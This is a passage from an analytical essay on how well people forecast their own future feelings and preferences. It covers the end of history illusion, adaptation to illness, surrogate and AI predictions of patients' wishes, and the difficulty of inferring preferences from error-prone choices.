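The researchers gave a short personality questionnaire to 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68. Some then answered it again as they thought they would in ten years, and the others as they would have ten years earlier. The researchers compared the changes that 18-year-olds predicted with the changes that 28-year-olds remembered, then did the same for 19- and 29-year-olds, and so on up to 58 and 68. Both groups in each pair were describing the same decade of life, although the researchers didn't follow anyone for ten years.

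On average, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked other people about their values, and about preferences such as their favourite food and their best friend. In another study of 170 people, one group said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years. Another group said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play within the next week.

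People in the main study seem to have remembered their past change accurately but predicted too little future change. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this because people might exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case the predictions could be right. They used data from 3,808 Americans who had completed a personality questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the Americans' two sets of answers scored 0.52, compared with 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change in the main study.

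That comparison is less conclusive than it seems, because answers to a questionnaire vary a little from day to day. Two sets collected ten years apart would differ even if nobody had changed. Someone who rates her present and future selves in one sitting doesn't add this noise. Some of the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 may therefore be noise, in which case people may also remember more change than they went through.

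The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a different problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Suppose a man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move by 15 points in the next ten years, but has no idea in which direction. His best single guess is the average of 35 and 65, which is 50. The researchers would record that he predicted no change, although he expects a change of 15 points. In general, if x is his score now and Y is his uncertain future score,

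|average of Y − x| ≤ average of |Y − x|

The left side is the change implied by his best guess, and the right side is the amount of change he should expect. The two are equal only if he is sure which way he will move. Otherwise the left side is smaller, so even perfect forecasters would seem to underestimate change.

The same problem affects the questions about preferences. If a woman thinks each of her five favourites has a 30% chance of changing, her best answer for each is "the same", yet she expects one or two of them to change. As Berreby noted, only one of the studies avoids this problem. In it, researchers asked 1,163 people directly how much they had changed as a person and how much they would change, and people again predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. But that study relies entirely on memory. The concert prices avoid both problems, but they are hypothetical,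 and people can lose interest in a band because it has got worse, not because they have changed.

### Following the same people

Longitudinal studies, which measure the same people more than once, can show whether people remember changing more than they really did. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) surveyed 155 American students twice, a year apart, and another 203 shortly before and after they graduated. On average, the students remembered about half a standard deviation less change than the researchers had measured, and they had predicted even less than they remembered.

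Noise in the questionnaires may also explain part of this. When other people took the study's five-item personality questionnaire twice in two weeks, their answers correlated at 0.80. The correlation was 0.92 for a ten-item questionnaire, which was the only measure that didn't show the general pattern.

The students were more clearly wrong about the direction of change. On most measures, about as many got worse as got better, but they mostly predicted improvement. In the one-year study, students whose personality scores fell by an average of 12 points out of 100 had predicted a rise of nearly 4, while those whose scores rose by 13 had predicted a rise of nearly 8. Grouping students by their results exaggerates the gap between prediction and outcome, because nobody can foresee changes due to chance. But the students as a whole also predicted more improvement than they achieved.

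Older adults made a similar mistake about life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, analysed data on 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10 in three surveys about nine years apart. At the second survey, they also predicted what their rating would be in ten years. About 38% correctly predicted how far their rating would move, 36% expected too little movement and 26% too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change (about 64%), but even more were either accurate or expected too little (about 74%).

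Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) that a stable average can hide many people moving up and down. Busseri and Harris confirmed in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (2020) that people had predicted slightly less movement than they experienced (0.82 points against 0.97). But people had also expected their ratings to rise by about 0.2 points on average, and the average didn't rise at all. Those in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies expected too much decline. The 0.15-point gap in the amount of movement is small enough that noise and Ellenberg's problem could explain it, but they couldn't easily explain why people expected a rise that didn't happen.

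In the 2019 paper, people's life satisfaction when they made their predictions was a better guide than the predictions to who would be most satisfied nine years later. It correlated at 0.52 with their satisfaction at the third survey, while the predictions correlated at 0.36. Older people's mistaken pessimism explains only part of this gap, since adjusting for age changes the published correlations to about 0.51 for earlier satisfaction and 0.40 for predictions.

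People may underestimate change more for personality than for life satisfaction. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The participants thought personality changed less than almost anything else. But in surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. The Americans were judging people in general, though, not themselves. The tendency to underestimate change may also be partly cultural. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected to change less than they remembered changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

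### Living with illness and disability

People who underestimate how far they will adapt to an illness will overestimate how unhappy it will make them. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005) with 49 people whose kidneys had failed and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week. For seven days, everyone carried a device that beeped at random times, and at each beep they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

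The patients' moods averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the healthy participants imagined being on dialysis for at least a year, they expected to feel considerably worse than the patients actually did. They also underestimated their own usual mood, which may have contributed to the error. Immune neglect may have contributed too. The patients may have made a related mistake, since they thought they would have been much happier if they had never been ill, according to the BPS Research Digest.

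The study could have missed an effect of dialysis on mood. With 49 pairs, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.23 points, or about half a standard deviation. Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and those who felt worst may have refused. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, a later study of 156 patients, found that many were more tired and in a worse mood after each session, which a weekly average can hide. Patients may also use the scale differently. Someone who has been very ill might call an ordinary afternoon "very pleasant". *Are they really that happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) describes this problem as a lingering concern in this research.

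Following people from before they became disabled avoids some of these problems. Richard Lucas did this in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), using two large national surveys that included 679 and 272 people who had become disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little over the following years. The dialysis study could have missed a fall at the lower end of that range.

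These results are compatible because people can feel fairly cheerful from hour to hour and still judge that their lives are worse than before, and because some conditions are harder to get used to than others. A healthy person who expects constant misery on dialysis is probably wrong, but she would also be wrong to expect to adapt completely to every disability.

### Whose valuation should health policy use?

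Health services often have to compare treatments for very different conditions. One way is to count a healthy year as 1 and a year of illness as less, such as the 0.56 at which dialysis patients rated their lives or the 0.39 that healthy people guessed. The difference can change which treatment looks like better value:

| Treatment | Value using healthy people's rating | Value using patients' rating |
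|---|---|---|
| Gives a dialysis patient ten more years of life on dialysis | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Gives a patient ten healthy years instead of ten years on dialysis | 6.1 | 4.4 |

If healthy people exaggerate how bad dialysis is, using their ratings overstates the value of cures and understates the value of keeping dialysis patients alive. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) note in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* that British decisions about new drugs relied on ratings from the general public, which could contain this mistake.

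Using patients' moods instead can understate how much patients value their health. If people on dialysis were exactly as happy as everyone else, preventing kidney failure would seem to have no value beyond the extra years of life. Loewenstein and Ubel asked people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties, to imagine that they had 120 months to live. The median patient would give up 18 of those months to have normal bowels for the rest.

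Some of that willingness may come from overestimating how much happier they would be without the colostomy, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. A person may want to be able to swim or travel without planning around her bowels, even if these things would hardly affect her average mood. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that policymakers can't rely on choices or feelings alone, and need to combine them in ways that depend on the case. This seems right, although it leaves open how much weight to give each. Better forecasts of what a condition feels like wouldn't settle how much a lost ability matters.

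### Wishes about life-sustaining treatment

In an advance directive, a person states which treatments she would want if she became too ill to decide. She may write it years before anyone uses it, so it matters whether her wishes will last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about their wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of the preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients had more stable preferences than older people who weren't seriously ill, and wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it.

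A figure of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people gave each answer. If everyone answered at random, with an 80% chance of refusing a treatment each time, 68% would still give the same answer twice (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Results also depend on how change is defined. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a more recent review, counts any change during a study as instability. A patient who changes her mind once and then returns to her original view is therefore counted as unstable, and longer studies will tend to find more instability.

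Some changes in what people want may depend on their current state. Ditto, Jacobson and colleagues (2006), in *Context Changes Choices*, interviewed older adults every year and again soon after any hospital stay. Just after leaving hospital, people wanted less life-sustaining treatment than before, but by the next yearly interview their wishes had largely returned to what they had been. This resembles an empathy gap, and suggests that the weeks after a hospital stay may be a bad time to write a directive that someone might use years later.

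A preference can also stay the same for years without being an accurate prediction. A healthy woman could say every year for 20 years that she wouldn't want to live on a ventilator, and never find out whether she was right. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation in their current health, but that fewer would if they were terminally ill or dependent on others. Patients who expect to refuse treatment if they become dependent might still refuse it when that happens, or they might find dependence more bearable than they had imagined. Researchers can find out only by asking the same people again after their health has declined, and by then many of the people for whom an advance directive matters most can no longer answer.

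### Experiences that no one can imagine beforehand

All these studies assume that a person can at least make a forecast, even if it is a bad one. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argued that for some major decisions she can't make one at all, or not in the way people usually try to. Applied to Paul's main example, having a first child, the argument runs as follows:

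1. To choose rationally, a woman must be able to judge how valuable each option would be to her. For a choice like this, that depends largely on what living with the result would be like.
2. She can't know what some experiences are like until she has had them. Someone who has never tasted a durian can't work out its taste from a description, and Paul thinks the same is true of having one's own child.
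3. Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about most. A woman who lives for her work may care more about her daughter once she has one.
4. So she can't judge the value of having a child by imagining it, and she can't assume that the values she judges it by now will still be hers afterwards.
5. She therefore can't choose rationally by predicting how it would feel to be a parent and comparing that with how it would feel not to be one.

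Paul illustrates this with an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that they love it and that no human could understand. But they now have vampires' tastes, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their enthusiasm.

Paul suggests that a person can still rationally choose to have a child, based instead on whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become.

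### Replies to Paul

Richard Pettigrew (2015), in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory*, replied that a woman who doesn't know how much she would value parenthood can treat this like any other uncertainty. She lists the values it might turn out to have for her and gives each a probability:

expected value = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values her childless life at 4. She thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −5. The expected value of parenthood is then 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, which is more than 4, so she should have a child. She can reach this answer without knowing what parenthood feels like, as long as she has some evidence for the probabilities, such as how it has turned out for people like her.

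Paul objects that this asks her to set aside her own point of view and decide her life from statistics, as a stranger might. Many people would dislike choosing that way, but this doesn't make it irrational. Patients accept operations they can't imagine because of what surgeons tell them about the results. A better objection is that parents differ a great deal and the woman can't tell which of them she would resemble, so she may not know which statistics apply to her. This makes the probabilities uncertain, but it doesn't make the decision impossible.

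The formula doesn't settle which values she should use if having a child would change them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the values she has at different times. Suppose she now values parenthood at 2 and a childless life at 6. She would value parenthood at 9 if she had a child, and would still value her childless life at 6 if she didn't. With equal weight on her present and future values, parenthood scores 5.5, which is lower than the childless life's 6. With two-thirds of the weight on her future values, parenthood scores higher, at about 6.7. The result therefore depends on the weights, which someone still has to choose. The method also assumes that her values at different times can be measured on the same scale.

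Other philosophers reject the first premise, because how an experience feels is only one reason for choosing it. A woman might have a child because she wants to raise someone, or decide against it because she has promised to look after her mother. She can weigh those reasons without imagining what parenthood would be like. This reply works less well for someone whose main question is whether she would enjoy being a parent.

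### Ignorance and bias

Paul's claim is about what a person can know, so it doesn't depend on evidence that people make biased forecasts. Someone could correctly guess how happy she would be as a parent and still, on Paul's view, not know what being a parent would be like. Conversely, people who have just eaten know what hunger is like but still underestimate how much it will change what they want.

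The difference affects what could help. If healthy people overestimate how unhappy they would be on dialysis because they forget that they would adapt, reminding them should help, and in some of the earlier experiments it did. If they can't imagine life on dialysis at all, a reminder may still help them predict their mood more accurately, but it won't tell them what the days are like. An accurate prediction is enough for a patient who only wants to know whether she would probably be content, but not for one who wants to choose by imagining herself in each life.

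## Can anyone else predict a person's feelings better?

Someone who can't imagine what an experience will be like can ask a person who has just had it. Psychologists call this surrogation, and the person asked a surrogate. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson, 2009) found that a stranger's report predicted people's feelings better than their own imagination did.

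### Asking a stranger

Thirty-three female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, with details such as his age, home town and favourite film. The others saw only how much another student had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date and then saw the information she had missed, so all the women went on their dates with the same kinds of information.

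According to Time, forecasts based on the stranger's rating had errors 49% smaller than those based on the profile. Yet National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that 75% of the women thought the profile was the better guide to the date they had just had, and 84% thought it would be better for a future one.

In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal their personality type, and the researchers then assigned them all the least flattering type. Students who predicted their reaction from another student's reaction made errors 63% smaller than those who had read descriptions of the types.

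The speed-date result doesn't show that the women learned which men they would like. Those who saw the profiles predicted too little enjoyment overall, so any rating in the right range might have improved their forecasts, even a rating of a different man. And because every woman saw the stranger's rating before her date, a high rating may have helped her enjoy it, which would make forecasts based on the rating look more accurate.

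A stranger's report has the advantage of reflecting everything that happened, including things a forecaster would overlook. In an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was predicted their later feelings badly, perhaps because they thought about the prize and forgot the task. Those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted accurately.

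People usually know both something about an event and how others felt about it. In *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) tested whether people can use both kinds of information. They asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine being diagnosed with an illness and predict their happiness a year later. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Others read only that ten people with the illness, which was not identified, rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average. The rest read both.

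People who had only the patients' rating predicted the most happiness, those who had only the description predicted the least, and those who had both were in between, so knowing about dialysis made them discount what the patients said. Even people who had only the rating expected to be less happy than the patients were. In further studies, changing the number of patients behind the rating made no difference.

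Walsh and Ayton think people discount other people's reports of their feelings because they see themselves as different. But the study compared participants' predictions with the average for dialysis patients, not with how the participants themselves would have felt. The participants' average age was 21, and they may have been right that they would mind dialysis more than the patients did.

### When other people's reports mislead

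In *Pleasure by Proxy* (Lambert, 2010), Gilbert says that people's reactions are more alike than they realise, since everyone likes ice cream more than gall-bladder surgery. That is true, but few people need help choosing between those two. A stranger's report is less useful to someone choosing between two jobs or two films, because different options suit different people.

A simple model shows how much less. Suppose people's enjoyment of something varies around its average with a standard deviation of s. A woman's own forecasts miss by a constant amount b, plus a random error with a standard deviation of e. Then the average squared errors are

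her own forecast: b² + e²

one stranger's report: 2s²

the average of n strangers' reports: s² × (1 + 1/n)

The error for one stranger includes s² twice because both the woman and the stranger may be unusual. If she instead asks a friend whose tastes correlate with hers at r, the error is 2s² × (1 − r). The table shows the typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) on a scale from 0 to 100, using invented values of 15 for b and 10 for e.

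| Basis of the forecast | Similar tastes (s = 10) | Varied tastes (s = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Her own imagination | 18 | 18 |
| One stranger | 14 | 28 |
| Average of ten strangers | 10 | 21 |
| One friend (r = 0.5) | 10 | 20 |

When people have similar tastes, a person can predict her feelings better by asking anyone else than by trusting her own judgment. When tastes vary a lot, her own judgment is better unless she can find someone whose tastes are very close to hers.

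Experiments on music and short films are consistent with this. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2017) reports that the benefit of consulting other people depends partly on how varied they are and how similar their tastes are to one's own. In the film study, participants watched clips, predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, and watched them a week later. Averages of other participants' judgments helped to predict what each person would enjoy. IESE Business School's *Taste Test* (2018) adds that 10 to 15 well-chosen opinions may be enough, and that similar tastes matter more when a person already knows the thing well.

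Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found in *Predicting what we will like* that a stranger's reaction is sometimes as good a guide to what a person will like as a friend's reaction, and that a friend's advice is sometimes no better than hearing how someone else felt. This may be because people choose their friends for reasons that have little to do with taste in films.

Gilbert also warns that a report must be recent, because people remember their past happiness poorly. So the woman with the job offer should ask people who live in the new city how they feel now. But anyone who hated the city has probably left, so a survey of its residents would miss them.

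### What relatives know

When patients are too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Researchers test relatives' predictions by giving a patient and a relative the same imaginary scenario, such as a coma after a stroke. The patient says which treatments she would want, and the relative independently predicts her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers.

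Relatives and other surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences correctly about 68% of the time, according to a review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71%.

Even these figures may overstate the surrogates' skill, because people can score well just by predicting what most patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports answers from 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. The table compares the surrogates with someone who always predicted the patients' most common answer.

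| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates correct | Always predicting the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In all three cases, predicting the most common answer for every patient would have been slightly more accurate. This comparison is a little unfair because the most common answer comes from the same patients, but the majorities were so large that it would have been easy to guess which answer was most common.

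Talking about treatment beforehand doesn't reliably improve surrogates' predictions. The review behind the 68% figure found no significant improvement. Some smaller studies did, including one in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. In *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, familiarity was associated with better predictions about lifestyle but not about health. One possible reason is that couples often see each other choose meals and holidays but may never see each other decide whether to go on a ventilator.

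None of these studies shows whether relatives can predict a patient's feelings better than she can. They compare relatives' predictions with her own forecast of what she would want in an imaginary scenario. If a healthy woman says she would refuse dialysis and her husband thinks she would get used to it and want to continue, his prediction counts as wrong, even though he may be right.

### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

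If relatives do no better than a guess based on other patients, a computer could make that guess more systematically. Rid and Wendler proposed this in 2014 as a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, values and treatment preferences. When a patient could no longer decide, a statistical model would use the answers of people like her to estimate what she would probably want.

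Critics object that this threatens her autonomy. A woman who has thought hard about how she wants to die might not want her doctors to follow the average wishes of other married Catholics in their seventies. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed training a language model on material from the patient herself, such as her social media posts.

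*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* also rejects the personalised predictor. One difficulty is that most people write a lot online but very little about treatments such as ventilators. If a patient has said nothing relevant, the model has to rely on what similar people want, and the objection about autonomy applies again. If she has clearly stated her wishes, a relative could just read them. The predictor would be most useful for patients in between, who have left many indirect signs of what they value. It isn't clear how many such patients there are, or how well a model can infer a treatment choice from those signs.

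Supporters reply that the alternative is a relative who is often wrong and finds the task very stressful. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* also points out that many of these decisions have no medically best answer, so doctors can't decide on medical grounds alone. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor but wanted the surrogate to make the final decision. Some worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minority groups.

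A personalised predictor would also be hard to check. Earp and colleagues proposed one but did not test it. A test would probably have to compare the model's predictions with healthy people's answers to imaginary scenarios, as tests of relatives' predictions do. A model could score very well on that test by reproducing people's mistakes about how they would feel.

### A person's own average, and simulated people

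The simplest statistical alternative to a person's forecast is the average of their past feelings, which would have been more accurate than the daily forecasts in the Australian smartphone study. Using an average doesn't require any insight, but it can't be used to predict how someone will feel about an event that has never happened to them, or which of two cities they would prefer.

Language models might predict a person's feelings better than the person can, because they can combine facts about that person with what many people have written about similar situations. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When participants retook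 the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing 69% by 81% gives 85%, the figure most people quote.

Some correction like this is fair, since nobody can predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks. But it makes the model sound more accurate than it was. Part of the 69% also comes from answers that most people give, as with the stroke patients. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex and race reached about 71% on the corrected measure, so the interview added about 14 points.

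Toubia and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. Over 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions, and a language model used some of each person's answers to predict others. The model was right about 72% of the time, while people who answered the same questions again matched their earlier answers about 82% of the time.

These studies mainly tested attitudes, personality traits and choices. They don't show whether a model can predict how a person will feel after an event, let alone predict it better than she can. A model that imitates her closely might also repeat her forecasting errors, such as wrongly predicting that she would be miserable without tenure.

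### Meeting an older self

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, December 2025) used a language model to help people imagine their futures. The participants were 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were unsure about a major decision, such as whether to go to medical school. Each named two options. Most then talked for at least seven minutes to one or more animated versions of themselves, 30 years older and speaking in a copy of their own voice. Each older self described life after taking one of the options. A control group thought the decision over as they usually would.

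The researchers measured whether participants changed their stated preference. Of those who met an older self for each option, 34% switched from one option to the other, compared with 11% of the control group. The effect of meeting only one older self is less certain, although the researchers call it significant in the abstract. Seven of the 38 people who met only the first option's older self moved towards that option, compared with three of the 37 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

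In another group, the model also generated a third option and an older self who had chosen it. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, it might suggest becoming a professor of bioengineering. Twenty percent of this group chose the new option, while 3% of the control group chose something other than their original two. But nobody suggested a third option to the control group, so a written suggestion might have worked as well as the avatar.

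The study doesn't show that anyone forecast their feelings more accurately, and nobody will know for 30 years how participants' lives turn out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe the older selves as simulations rather than prophecies. They designed every older self to describe how its path could turn out well, which seems likely to encourage people who already expect too much from a career. Talking to an older self did no more than thinking alone to reduce participants' inner conflict about the decision or make them feel closer to their future selves.

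### When a prediction changes the choice

People may also act differently because they believe that someone has predicted what they will do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in March 2026 with 1,305 people and a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice. The second box held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and was otherwise empty. Their choice could not change what was inside, so taking both boxes would always earn them $1 more.

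Even so, between 41% and 45% of participants gave up the certain dollar and took only the second box, compared with 15% to 26% when they believed a random process had filled it. In two of the studies combined, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. In a set of imaginary scenarios, predictions by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

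Some philosophers think taking one box is rational if the predictor is good, because people who take one box will then usually find $3 in it. But these participants had no evidence that the AI was any good, and it actually predicted nothing. They also didn't see a prediction before they chose. The results therefore show that believing a prediction has been made can change a choice, but not that seeing a particular forecast would.

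A repeated version of the game comes closer to that. After each of five rounds, participants saw what the AI had supposedly predicted. For half of them, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. More of them took both as the rounds went on, which was sensible because they kept finding the second box empty. Across all participants, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, although its predictions never changed.

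A forecasting system can therefore appear to improve because people adapt to it. To find out whether it predicts people better than they predict themselves, researchers need to test it on people who haven't seen its forecasts. Forecasts can change feelings too. People who heard that a cartoon was funny laughed more at it. A forecast can also prevent itself from coming true. If a system tells the woman with the job offer that she will be lonely in the new city, she may join a choir in her first week there. Or she may turn the job down, and then nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

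## Can a system infer what people want from error-prone choices and statements?

Recommenders and AI assistants learn from what people click, watch and accept, and rarely ask them to predict what they will want or feel. Their designers usually rely on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. But people also choose things because they are hungry, tired or tempted, and the reasons they give for their choices can be wrong.

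### One habit, two explanations

Suppose Maya and Lena both open a video app at eleven every night. Each gets 6 units of pleasure straight away (all the numbers here are invented). Being tired the next day makes Maya 4 units worse off and Lena 10. Maya has no present bias, but Lena has a β of 0.5, so at eleven o'clock she counts only half of the next day's loss.

| | Pleasure tonight | Cost tomorrow | How it looks at eleven o'clock | Opens the app? | Value with tomorrow counted in full |
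|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (β = 1) | 6 | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Lena (β = 0.5) | 6 | 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Yes | −4 |

A system that only records when people open the app can't distinguish Maya from Lena. If its designers start out 70% sure that a user is like Maya, they should still be 70% sure after a year of records, because a user like Lena would have opened the app just as often. Yet making the app easier to open would help Maya and harm Lena.

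The designers could look at what happens when tomorrow's cost rises, for example because of an early meeting. That doesn't help in this example either, because Maya and Lena would both stay off the app if the meeting added more than 2. Maya's cost would rise from 4 to more than 6. Lena's would rise to more than 12, but she counts only half of it, which is also more than 6.

Economists often use changes like this, which affect later payoffs but not present ones, to measure how much people discount the future. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) showed that several discount factors can fit the same choices, even in a standard model without present bias. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studied people who know about their own present bias. It found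 that such data usually determine how strong the bias is, but that the bias is hard to estimate precisely because the data don't capture changes of mind well.

The designers could test directly for a change of mind by offering on Monday to block the app on Thursday night. Maya would refuse. Lena would accept, because on Monday she halves both the pleasure and the cost, and the pleasure (3) is then less than the cost (5).

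Tess gets the same pleasure from the videos as Maya, with the same downside of 4 units, and has no present bias. During the day, she underestimates her enjoyment and expects only 3 units of pleasure. Because that is less than the downside, she accepts the block too, and she opens the app on any night when it isn't blocked. Tess and Lena make the same choices, but only Lena is right to want the block.

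### Building the error into the calculation

If researchers know what kinds of mistake people make, they can allow for them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for someone walking through a small simulated town to get lunch. The calculation has five steps:

1. List the possible people. Each one has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a discount rate k (which may be zero) and a tendency to act at random. Some foresee their own discounting and others don't.
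2. For each possible person, work out how good each move would look to them. An outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value.
3. Turn this into probabilities. The chance of a move is proportional to e^(α × expected utility), so a person with an α of 0 moves at random and one with a very high α nearly always makes the move that looks best.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the moves the person actually made, then multiply by how likely this kind of person seemed beforehand.
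5. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and add up the shares of everyone who prefers a given restaurant.

The second step allows for temptation. In an example with invented numbers, a donut is worth 6 when a woman eats it and −4 one step later, while lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 8. Her k is 1. When she sets out, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The donut looks worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.7 and the café 8/6 = 1.3, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut looks worth 6 − 4/2 = 4, and the café, now two steps away, looks worth 8/3 = 2.7. With an α of 1, she has a 79% chance of going in. A woman who foresaw this might take a longer route that avoided the shop.

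In the fourth step, the conclusion can depend heavily on prior beliefs. Suppose researchers see a man eat donuts twice, then take a long detour to the café. They consider two explanations. He may prefer the café but be easily tempted, in which case each choice had a probability of 0.8. Or he may prefer donuts and occasionally act at random, in which case the probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplied together, the probability of all three choices is 0.512 under the first explanation and 0.081 under the second. If the researchers initially considered the explanations equally likely, there is now an 86% chance that he prefers the café. If they had initially given the first explanation only a 10% chance, the figure would be 41%, and he would be more likely to prefer donuts.

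In a similar case, Evans and colleagues calculated a 59% chance that an imaginary diner who had chosen donuts twice and the café once preferred the café. When they left temptation out of the model, they inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as random. They then showed the same three choices to 50 people, and 54% thought the diner preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges wouldn't show that the inference was right, since nobody knows what an imaginary diner really prefers.

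The people in these experiments also saw that the choices were ambiguous. When they didn't know how well the diner knew the town, they most often explained a detour or an unexpected donut by his tastes or mistaken beliefs rather than by temptation. For example, he might not have known about a closer donut shop.

Errors can sometimes make people's wants easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two rewards she preferred, so her choice wouldn't reveal her preference. An optimist would take the risk and head for the reward she wanted more. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) also proves that, under certain conditions, people's decisions under uncertainty reveal how they trade off two kinds of mistake, even if they don't decide optimally. For instance, someone who takes an umbrella when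 there is only a 10% chance of rain probably minds getting wet much more than carrying it. But if she overestimates the chance of rain, her dislike of getting wet may be weaker than her choice suggests, and researchers have to know about her error to correct for it.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

One might hope to discover people's errors from their behaviour, given enough data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They considered a system that already knows what a person would do in every situation. To explain this behaviour, it needs a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which describes how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. An explanation fits if

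p(R) = π

where π is everything she would do. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner makes the equation true. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the person wants.

So Lena's behaviour fits some very odd explanations. She may want nothing at all and open the app anyway. She may always want to do exactly what she does, and so never make a mistake. Or she may hate everything she does and always choose the worst option.

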